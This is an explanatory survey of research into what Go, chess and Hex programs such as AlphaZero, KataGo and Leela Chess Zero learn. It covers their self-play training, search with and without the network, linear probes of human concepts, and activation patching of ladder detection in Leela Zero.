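# What superhuman game-playing AI learns: interpretable strategies or narrow patterns

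## How Go and chess programs are trained, and what the question asks

AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are computer programs that play Go or chess better than any human. Each combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves for a position, with a search that tries those moves out. Programmers supplied the rules and a training procedure, and the programs improved by playing millions of games against themselves. Nobody wrote down how to pick a good move, so it is an open question what the programs have learned. They may have learned strategies that a strong player would recognise and could put into words, or many patterns that work in the positions that usually come up and fail elsewhere.

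AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on such programs, recalls that computer Go had stayed around strong amateur level for years and that experts expected such a win to take at least another decade. AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and began from random play, and DeepMind (2017) reported that it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Later that year, AlphaZero extended the procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Volunteers then built open-source versions: Leela Zero follows AlphaGo Zero and plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero and plays chess. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, is a later open-source Go program that many players use for study. The chess engine Stockfish,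 which is often used as a yardstick for these programs, grew out of an older tradition of handwritten evaluation rules and very fast search.

### The rules of Go

Go has fewer rules than chess. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board. The ko rule stops players from repeating a position forever.

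A group lives, meaning the opponent can never capture it, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes at once, because a single stone played in either one has no liberties. Much of the fighting in Go is about whether a group can make a second eye before the opponent prevents it.

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the defender extends to get two, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The group dies if the ladder reaches the edge, but if it runs into one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide a fight in a corner, and a player has to follow the chase to its end to know the result.

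The game stops when both players pass. Under the scoring that most programs use, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points it surrounds. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi. In a 2026 interview with the writer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse put fair komi at about 7.5 points. A weaker player can take Black and place extra stones before White's first move. Morse estimated that a two-stone handicap is worth roughly 18 points.

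### What the network puts out

The network receives the board as a stack of grids filled with numbers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version. Twelve grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, others record castling rights and repetitions, and the input covers the last eight positions of the game. Twenty blocks of layers process this stack, and two small parts at the end produce the outputs.

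One of these outputs, from the policy network, is a probability for each legal move. The other, from the value network, is an estimate of who will win. In modern programs the two networks share nearly all their layers. In AlphaZero the value is a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win).

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give an example of Leela Chess Zero's policy in an endgame with 24 legal moves, exactly one of which is checkmate. The network puts 68.7% on the mate and 26.6% on another check that does not mate. The mate is the most probable move, but a program that drew its moves at random from these probabilities would miss it about 31% of the time.

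### The self-play loop

The training procedure turns a random network into a strong one by having it copy the results of its own search. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, laid it out in 2017, the loop for AlphaGo Zero runs like this:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first policies and values are noise.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 visits. Each visit follows a line of moves until it arrives at a position that the search has not yet looked at, runs the network there, and carries the value back up the line. Every move in the tree keeps a count of its visits and an average of the values below it.
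3. The program chooses its move from the visit counts. For the first 30 moves it draws in proportion to them, so that the games differ from one another. After that it takes the most visited move.
4. When the game is over, the rules name the winner. Each position from the game now carries two labels: π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
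5. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the policy p comes closer to π and the value v closer to z. The adjusted network, if it beats the old one clearly enough, plays the next batch of games.

In the first three-day run this produced 4.9 million games. AlphaZero skips the test match in the last step and updates one network continually. Both programs minimise the same quantity in training:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + a penalty on large weights

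The squared term grows with the error in the network's forecast of the result. If the network put the value at 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The middle term is larger when the policy differs more from the search. If the search gave three quarters of its visits to one move and one quarter to another, a 50–50 policy makes this term 0.69, and a 75–25 policy brings it to its minimum of 0.56. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise its games.

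The program improves by repeatedly training the policy to match the visit counts, which usually favour stronger moves than the policy that guided the search.

Leela Chess Zero now trains new networks on existing games, because generating games takes by far the most computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained their network on a fixed archive of games that an earlier Leela network had played in 2024, at 600 search visits per move. In early experiments, they found that the type of network that produced the games hardly mattered, and they concluded that the strength of the search being copied matters far more than the network inside it.

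Both labels in this procedure come from the program's own play, so they can be wrong about a position. The visit shares record how often the search explored each move, guided by the network being trained. The result records which of two copies of the program won. If both copies misjudge some kind of position in the same way, neither will exploit the other's mistake, and the games may never correct it. Positions that the program avoids rarely appear in the training data. The learned knowledge could therefore be narrow, though this doesn't prove that it is.

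### How the search divides its visits

At every step of a visit the search takes the move with the highest score, and the score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found below the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave the move (its prior), n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the sum gradually depends more on Q.

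Take c = 1.5, and suppose that 100 visits have gone into a position, all of them to one move with a prior of 0.90. Another move has a prior of 0.01 and no visits yet. AlphaGo Zero's search sets the Q of an untried move to 0, which is the value of an even game. The untried move therefore scores

0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.15

and the favourite scores

Q + 1.5 × 0.90 × 10 / 101 = Q + 0.134.

So the search does not try the other move until the favourite's Q drops below about 0.016, which is barely better than an even game.

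The search takes longer to try the unlikely move when the player is doing well. If the favourite's Q stays at 0.5, which corresponds to winning three games in four, the same formula (ignoring all other moves) gives about 1,285 visits before the search first tries the unlikely move. McGrath and colleagues trained their AlphaZero networks with 800 visits per move. An unlikely move that wins outright would get none of these, its share in π would be zero, and training would then lower its prior further. The next network's search can therefore miss the move too.

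To counter this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors during self-play, one quarter noise to three quarters policy, so that every move has some chance of a visit. But the noise applies only to the position at the top of the search tree, so it doesn't help a surprising move that comes three moves into a line.

It is harder to say how often low priors do harm in practice. Miłosz and colleagues looked at chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong without any search. In 71% of them, the solution was the network's second choice, which even a brief search would examine early on. The other puzzles are more troubling because when the researchers trained the network further by self-play, again without search, it learned to solve many of the near misses but none of the puzzles where it had initially given the solution a probability below about 5%.

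### What people supply, what training adds, and what the search adds

A good move by KataGo can come partly from what its programmers built in, from what it learned in training, or from the search it runs during the game. Claims about what the program "knows" are of little use until we know which of these contributed.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero little knowledge of Go. They list the rules, including a scoring method that gives a definite result for any final position; the board's grid structure, which they built into the shape of the network; and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original, which they used to multiply the training data. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), does not use these symmetries, because chess pawns move in only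 one direction. It still has the rules, which its search uses constantly to work out what position a move leads to.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, lists several extra inputs that ordinary program code computes for the network: the liberties of groups, the areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing, a detail of the komi, and ladders. To measure their effect, Wu trained a version without these inputs and without two small speed-ups for the end of the game. Together, the inputs and speed-ups made learning noticeably faster, but they accounted for only a small part of KataGo's overall gain in efficiency.

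Because KataGo receives ladder information as input, finding that information inside its network would not show that it had learned to detect ladders. AlphaGo Zero had no such input and had to learn ladders on its own. It did so surprisingly late, long after it had begun to play sensibly in openings and in fights over living groups, though ladders are among the first things human beginners learn. One likely reason is that its network consists of small local filters, so information about a stone on the far side of the board has to pass through many layers before it reaches the fight.

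Training sets the network's weights, which determine how it ranks moves and evaluates positions. The search adds calculation by following sequences of legal moves, so it can correct the network when it ranks a losing move highly, provided the search reaches the refutation. Because the network is good at selecting moves, the search can examine relatively few positions. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and did not lose a game.

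### Strength with and without search

Researchers can test how much of a program's skill comes from its network by switching off the search and having the program play the move the network ranks highest. They report the results on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player wins about three games in four. Elo ratings compare players within one pool of opponents and can be very misleading when used to compare players from different pools.

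In 2017, the AlphaGo Zero team compared the network's strength with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network rated 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the version with search.

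The best-known attempt to play chess without search came from Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to reproduce Stockfish's judgements of positions from 10 million games, rather than using self-play. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in blitz games against people on the website Lichess, but did worse against other programs. Leela's networks have since overtaken it. Monroe and colleagues entered their Leela network and DeepMind's in the same tournament, and Leela's came out ahead both when it played its top-ranked move directly and when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. The DeepMind model also uses the second method, which is really a search one move deep. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a different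 chess model, gives another rating for the DeepMind network, from games against Stockfish, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes the public rating list for full engines.

| Player | Thinking per move | Elo | Opponents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | network only | 3,055 | Go programs | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds of search | 5,185 | Go programs | Silver and colleagues |
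| DeepMind transformer | every legal move evaluated | 2,895 | people, Lichess blitz | *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* |
| DeepMind transformer | every legal move evaluated | 2,299 | chess programs | Monroe and colleagues |
| DeepMind transformer | every legal move evaluated | 2,505 | Stockfish | *CHSM8* |
| Leela Chess Zero, new network | network only | 2,374 | chess programs | Monroe and colleagues |
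| Leela Chess Zero, new network | every legal move evaluated | 2,466 | chess programs | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero, full engine | full search | 3,444 | chess engines, April 2026 | *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* |

The three middle rows give ratings for the same DeepMind transformer that differ by almost 600 points. Miłosz and colleagues therefore refuse to call any of these networks a grandmaster without search. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls where grandmasters earn the title. The evidence from play against people is thin. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) put an older Leela network on Lichess without search and got ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300, depending on the speed of the games. In *Tracing the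 Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin and colleagues report that the current Leela network won 5–0 against a single player rated above 2,100. It seems fair to describe these networks as master strength, but not as superhuman.

Miłosz and colleagues found that Leela's released network, used without search, solves 99.9% of mates in one but only 58% of mates in five. Puzzle scores are a poor measure of strength in whole games. When the same team trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its score on a large general set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo.

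Nobody disputes that the programs are superhuman when search is switched back on. On the April 2026 rating list, Stockfish stood at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. With the new network, Leela gained more than 100 points in Monroe and colleagues' tests and won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish. In Go, the best recent measure is a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo. He lost the first game and won the next two. Morse, who explained the match to Lantz, thought that Shin calculated better than KataGo, but that KataGo was better at judging which of two quite different positions was worth more. This is one teacher's opinion about three games, and KataGo played with some of its handicap settings turned down, but it fits the design, in which training supplies the judgement.

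Most studies of what these programs have learned examine the network without the search. McGrath and colleagues do this on purpose, because they are interested in the intuitive side of play. In chess, the network alone plays at about master strength, so such studies don't examine the full superhuman player, which combines the network with search.

### Three questions in one

"Interpretable strategies or narrow patterns" combines three questions, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

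Can people recognise what the network has learned? The evidence concerns concepts such as king safety in chess or a living group in Go. It covers whether the network's internal activity represents these concepts, whether the network uses them to choose its moves, and whether people can learn something new from the network.

One question is whether a program's knowledge holds in unusual positions. In self-play, a program learns from the positions that arise in its own games, but an opponent may steer the game toward others. KataGo has lost games it was winning because it misjudged large ring-shaped groups that had rarely appeared in its training games.

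One question is whether what a program learns works outside the game it was trained on. That might mean the same game with a changed rule, a different board game, or a task with no board. AlphaZero's success at Go, chess and shogi does not settle this. It shows that the same training method works for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each, so nothing learned in one game was used in another.

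Whether a program has learned recognisable strategies is a separate question from whether it plays reliably. A network might have a sound concept of king safety and still make mistakes when the starting position is rearranged. A complete table of endgame results gives perfect play in every position it covers but contains no recognisable strategy.

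## Which human concepts can be read from the networks

When a chess network processes a position, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives. In AlphaZero's network, each of the 20 blocks outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. The activations aren't labeled by meaning. To find out whether some combination of them tracks a concept such as king safety, researchers train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations alone.

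### How a linear probe works

The researchers start with a large set of positions for which they already know the value of the concept. They run each position through the network without changing its weights, and record the activations z at one layer. Then they fit

g(z) = w · z + b

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a side has a pinned knight, a further function squeezes the result into a probability. Finally, they test the probe on positions that played no part in fitting it.

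The probe is deliberately simple. A more powerful model could compute king safety from the placement of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about the network.

For concepts with a numerical value, the usual score is

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0. If the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from guessing the average, r² is 0.75.

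A probe's score means little without controls. A network can only rearrange the information already in the board it receives, so that a weighted sum can pick it out. One control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw board. Any improvement over that score comes from the network's processing. But even a network with random weights mixes its input into thousands of new combinations, some of which will help a probe by luck. Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score is due to this mixing.

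If a probe does clearly better than these controls, training has made the information easy to read at that layer. Later layers may still not use it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the concept, such as the number of pawns in front of the king instead of the king's safety. A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

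### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most thorough study of this kind is still McGrath and colleagues' 2022 journal paper. They drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions, keeping 30,000 more for testing. Because they used the same human games throughout, any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

The researchers took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine that evaluated positions by adding up handwritten terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote another 116 themselves, most of them simpler, such as forks, pins, open files and weaknesses in the pawn structure. Code computes all of these concepts, so nobody had to label positions by hand. For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe at every layer and at many checkpoints, which are copies of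 the network saved during a training run of one million steps. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network than from the board. The most striking example is Stockfish's total score, which combines all its handwritten terms. Probes could barely predict this score early in training, but their predictions began to improve after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps r² was above 0.75 from about the tenth layer. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but its network had learned something close to the evaluation that people wrote into Stockfish.

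The network's structure often explains the layer at which a concept appears. Its filters are local, so it needs several layers to trace a bishop's path across the board. The scores for checks and for captures of the queen therefore rise gradually over the early layers. The score for "the opponent is threatening mate in one" keeps rising through the whole network. To represent this threat, the network must account for the opponent's possible next moves, and McGrath and colleagues see this as evidence that it looks at least one move ahead.

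Some concepts become harder to read in later layers. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for differences in material peak at an early layer and then fall sharply. These concepts may be intermediate results that the network uses and then either discards or stores in a more complicated form. A study of only the last layer would have missed them.

### The order in which AlphaZero learned

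McGrath and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the value network's output at each checkpoint to see which concepts mattered for its evaluations. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 training steps near the values in beginners' books (a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine). When they used Stockfish's broader terms, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats from about 32,000. Space, meaning control of safe squares in the centre, began to matter late, and its weight stayed small.

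The program learned openings after it learned what pieces are worth. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over all legal first moves. Over roughly the next 35,000 steps, it settled on openings that any club player would know. For example, the combined probability of four standard replies to White's advance of the king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%. Refining these openings took hundreds of thousands more steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening only brings a tangible advantage once the program has learned the value of the pieces.

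Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached similar conclusions from the games alone. He looked at 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints before seeing the other results. In his view, the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. He thought the version at 64,000 was better at king safety, and the one at 128,000 predicted more precisely which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's reading, but it doesn't depend on probes.

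When the researchers repeated the training, concepts developed in much the same way, but opening preferences sometimes differed. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, Black has two main replies that theory rates about equally. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two favored the alternative almost as strongly. AlphaZero began training with all first moves equally likely and narrowed them down, whereas human players overwhelmingly preferred one first move in the earliest recorded games and diversified over the centuries.

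### What the probes failed to capture

Pawn concepts did worst. Probes never predicted well how many of a side's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as its bishop, and for a few concepts the score stayed near zero throughout. The probe design may partly explain this. To avoid overfitting 16,384 weights, the researchers penalised large weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, so each probe could use only a small part of the layer. This would most affect the probes for pawn concepts, because pawns are numerous and spread out.

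Some probe errors came from the definition of the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out captures before it evaluates a position. The probe's predictions differed because the network contains useful information that the formula leaves out.

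The chess engine Stockfish began using a neural network for its evaluations in 2020. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared this network with the engine's old handwritten evaluation. All the concepts probed were easier to read after the first hidden layer than from the input. But a weighted sum of the handwritten terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, and the king-safety term contributed almost nothing.

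The network seems to assess king safety better than the programmers' handwritten formula. When the researchers looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, they found that the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen near the king, and that the network's was more realistic. A probe that uses the formula as its answer key will therefore underrate the network's grasp of king safety, and could make the network appear to neglect it. This problem is hard to avoid because, as Sandmann and colleagues note, Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation in 2023, so researchers have no newer version to use as a source of concepts.

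### Hex, where researchers also tested use

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of whether a program can use a concept in play. It studied AlphaZero-type programs that played Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to join their two edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins.

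They tested nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces are both next to the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. Six others are also patterns for making or blocking connections. The last two concern cells that a player should leave alone, such as a dead cell, which can't affect the result no matter who fills it.

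For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern, and others had its pieces scattered around the board. As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, ran the rearranged boards through the network and fitted new probes. The rearranged boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex positions, so if a probe does much better on the real boards, the difference reflects what the network has learned about Hex.

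Most concepts passed this test, but the evidence was weaker for the two ladder patterns. A Hex ladder, like one in Go, is a forced sequence of moves in a line. Probes detected these patterns easily, but they did only slightly better on real boards than on the rearranged boards used as a control. The patterns lie along the edge and can take few forms, so they may be easy to spot without any knowledge of the game.

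To test the program's play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept on which the program would win if it responded correctly and lose if it didn't. In a bridge test, for instance, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other. By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting and blocking patterns to win.

The search began using the patterns before the policy network did. The probes' scores also began to rise only after the program's play had started to improve. The researchers conclude that search finds the patterns and training then copies them into the network, which is what one would expect from the self-play loop.

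Probes read patterns best in the final layers when the patterns could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when they were useful but far from decisive. This may be because the winning patterns feed directly into the choice of move, which the network makes at the end, but Lovering and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The program did less well at avoiding useless cells, which it still filled in 25% of the tests at the end of training. It may not have learned to recognize these cells, or it may have had no incentive to avoid them, because training rewards a win equally whether it comes quickly or slowly. In one winning position, the program took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations, without losing any reward.

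In every test of play, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program might pass by following a general rule of blocking such chains. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that results differed somewhat between concepts, which a single general rule would not explain. They did not alter the representations to see whether the program then played worse. Their study shows that the network represents a bridge and that the program can use one, but not whether the representation produces the move.

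### Go networks and the words of commentators

A program can detect a bridge in Hex or a pinned knight in chess. Much of what Go players talk about is harder to define, such as influence (the effect of stones at a distance), thickness (the strength of a group) and sente (the initiative). Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for detecting any of these three. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) avoided the need for such rules by using probes to predict which words a human commentator would use about a position.

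The researchers collected 9,524 full-board games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players, with 458,182 comments. They recorded whether the comment on each position contained any of 30 common Go terms, and did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control. They probed ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and a much weaker network that they had trained to imitate human games. The weaker network played at the level of a good amateur.

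Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment uses the word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Target of the probe | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Thickness | 0.70 | 0.74 |
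| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average of all keyword probes | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of four patterns that code can detect | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The Go terms were easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one of the same design. So the networks represent something related to these terms. However, the scores for words like "sente" are modest, and it is hard to know why, because commentators often leave out what both players already know and sometimes mention things that did not happen in the game. "Eye" scored only 0.73 for ELF OpenGo, although eyes decide whether groups live and ELF OpenGo plays far better than the commentators.

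The ordinary word "opponents", used as a control, scored 0.89 with ELF OpenGo, higher than nearly every Go term. This is a reason for caution, because the probes evidently pick up what teachers tend to write about in certain kinds of position as well as the concepts themselves.

In both networks, probes found the patterns that code can detect (walls, cuts, eyes and ladders) in early layers and the commentators' words in later ones. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to find, which fits the trouble Go programs have had learning them. The two networks' scores for individual words had a correlation of 0.97 despite the large gap in playing strength, so these probes barely detect what makes ELF OpenGo the better player.

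### Chess concepts without familiar openings

Networks might represent concepts well in ordinary positions because they have seen many similar ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces so that memorised openings no longer apply. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six strategic concepts. For standard chess, the researchers used an existing set of positions that experts had chosen to illustrate the same concepts.

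They probed DeepMind's transformer, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, and used three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18. The table gives the accuracy of the two linear probes, which did best, when fitted on standard chess. The sparse probe looks for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, using as few activations as possible. Logistic regression is the yes-or-no probe described earlier. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

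| Concept | Sparse probe: standard | Sparse probe: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
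| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |

All six concepts can still be read from the network, but less accurately. Accuracy falls least for control of the centre. With the sparse probe, it falls by about 11 points for knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects the knight) and central pawn play. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. But their own figures show a smaller average drop, about 8 points with the sparse probe and 7 with logistic regression, and most of the accuracy above guessing remains.

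The probe's accuracy depends more on the layer than on whether the positions come from standard chess or Chess960. The sparse probe is most accurate at layers 2 to 5, where it reaches 80 to 85% on the clearer concepts in standard chess. By layer 15, accuracy on most concepts is between 50 and 65%. With Chess960 positions, accuracy falls steeply in the first layers and then levels off, and for central pawn play it drops from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. The concepts that the probe can still detect in Chess960 are therefore mostly in the early layers.

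It seems too strong to call the later representations "alien", as the researchers do. McGrath and colleagues also saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers, and thought the network might have already used them or stored them in a more complex form. The linear probes here also read the activations at only one point in the transformer's input sequence, so they would miss information held elsewhere. A third probe, which read the whole sequence, did even worse, but that result is hard to interpret because there were so few labelled positions.

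The larger problem is that Lomasov and colleagues report no control with the raw board or an untrained network. Early layers are close to the input, so some of the 85% may come from the board itself. The drop on Chess960 may also be due to the probe rather than the network. A probe fitted to standard positions may have learned where knight outposts usually occur in standard games, and would then fail on unfamiliar boards even if the network represented the outposts well. Probes fitted only on Chess960 positions often did worse than probes from standard chess. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to parse, but 40 examples of a concept are very few for fitting a probe.

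The study shows that probes fitted to standard chess transfer imperfectly to Chess960. This result is weak evidence that the network has merely memorised patterns.

### Do probes find only what researchers look for?

Critics of probing object that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought to name, and that it may find information the network never uses.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, point out that studying a program through human concepts reveals only the knowledge that people and the program share. They used unsupervised methods to look for AlphaZero's other concepts, then taught some of them to grandmasters.

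McGrath and colleagues searched for patterns in the network without specifying any chess concepts in advance. They compressed the 256 activations at each square into 36 recurring patterns per layer, then looked at where on the board each pattern was active. Some were easy to recognise. One showed diagonal moves, starting with moves of three squares or fewer in the first layer. Another, in the third layer, showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Finding human-recognisable quantities this way supports the probe results. But the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, so a list of successful probes may describe only a small part of what the network computes.

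The complaint about unused information is harder to answer. The Hex tests partly answer it by showing that the program can act on a concept. For Leela Chess Zero, Sandmann and colleagues take the moves each layer would favour and calculate how they would change each of Stockfish's concepts. Suppose a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises mobility by 2 and 30% to a move that lowers it by 1. The expected change is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so the moves this layer favours raise mobility on average. This connects concepts to choices, though a layer may favour a mobility-raising move for some other reason.

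The more recent *Playing Dumb* (2026) connects concepts to mistakes in Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. The paper changes the skill setting while keeping the weights fixed, and measures how well probes can read 172 chess concepts. It also collects positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low skill settings but not at higher ones. In 93.6% of these positions, the low-skill predictions mishandle at least one of the 172 concepts that the high-skill predictions get right. The concepts seem relevant to the network's choices, although with so many of them, some would probably fit by chance.

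A direct test would be to change the activations that represent a concept and check whether the network chooses a different move. McGrath and colleagues considered this but saw two difficulties. First, chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Second, changing the activations directly may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its response would then mean little. None of the probing studies of AlphaZero, Hex or Go made such a change, but researchers have since intervened on the activations of Leela Chess Zero, including on sparse features that they did not have to name in advance.

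## Whether the networks look ahead or rely on rules of thumb

Before a strong chess player gives up a piece, they work out what happens if the opponent takes it. A policy network produces its move probabilities in one pass through its layers, without trying any moves. It may therefore choose moves by rules of thumb about the current position, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. It may also have learned to compute later moves inside its layers. Probes alone can't show which it does, so researchers change the activations and measure how the move probabilities change.

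### How activation patching works

The main method, activation patching, requires two almost identical positions that have different best moves, perhaps because one has an extra pawn.

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability of the best move.
2. Run it on the altered position and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as one square at one layer, with those saved from the altered position. Let the later layers continue as usual.
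4. Compare the new probability of the best move with the one from step 1.

If the probability falls sharply, the network needed the information stored at that place. If it hardly changes, the place may be unimportant, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Ablation sets the activations to zero instead of swapping them. It is more likely to put the network into an unrealistic state, which is the risk that McGrath and colleagues raised. Patching reduces this risk because the replacement values come from a real board, but the mixture of two boards is still artificial.

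### Ladders in Leela Zero

A 2023 experiment applied patching to the Go program Leela Zero, whose network, unlike KataGo's, receives no ladder information as input. In each of 50 pairs of boards, both boards showed the start of the same ladder, but one also had a defending stone in the ladder's path. The network typically gave the move that continues the chase a probability of about 40% without this stone and 3.4% with it, so it usually detected when the ladder would fail.

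Leela Zero's network has 40 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Overwriting a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks with its values from the board with the blocking stone changed just 1,805 numbers but produced 80% of the stone's full effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is enough to lower a probability of 40% to below 6%. The next most important channel produced only 16% of the full effect.

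The signal also forms about as early as the network's design allows. Information can travel at most two points per block in each direction, so in one example it took at least four blocks for the blocking stone to affect the ladder move. By the fifth block, channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards.

However, moving one stone so that there was no longer a ladder barely changed this channel, though it completely changed the network's move probabilities. The channel seems to signal only a stone in the relevant direction, not a ladder, and other parts of the network must detect that a ladder has begun. The channel also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three have similar early signals.

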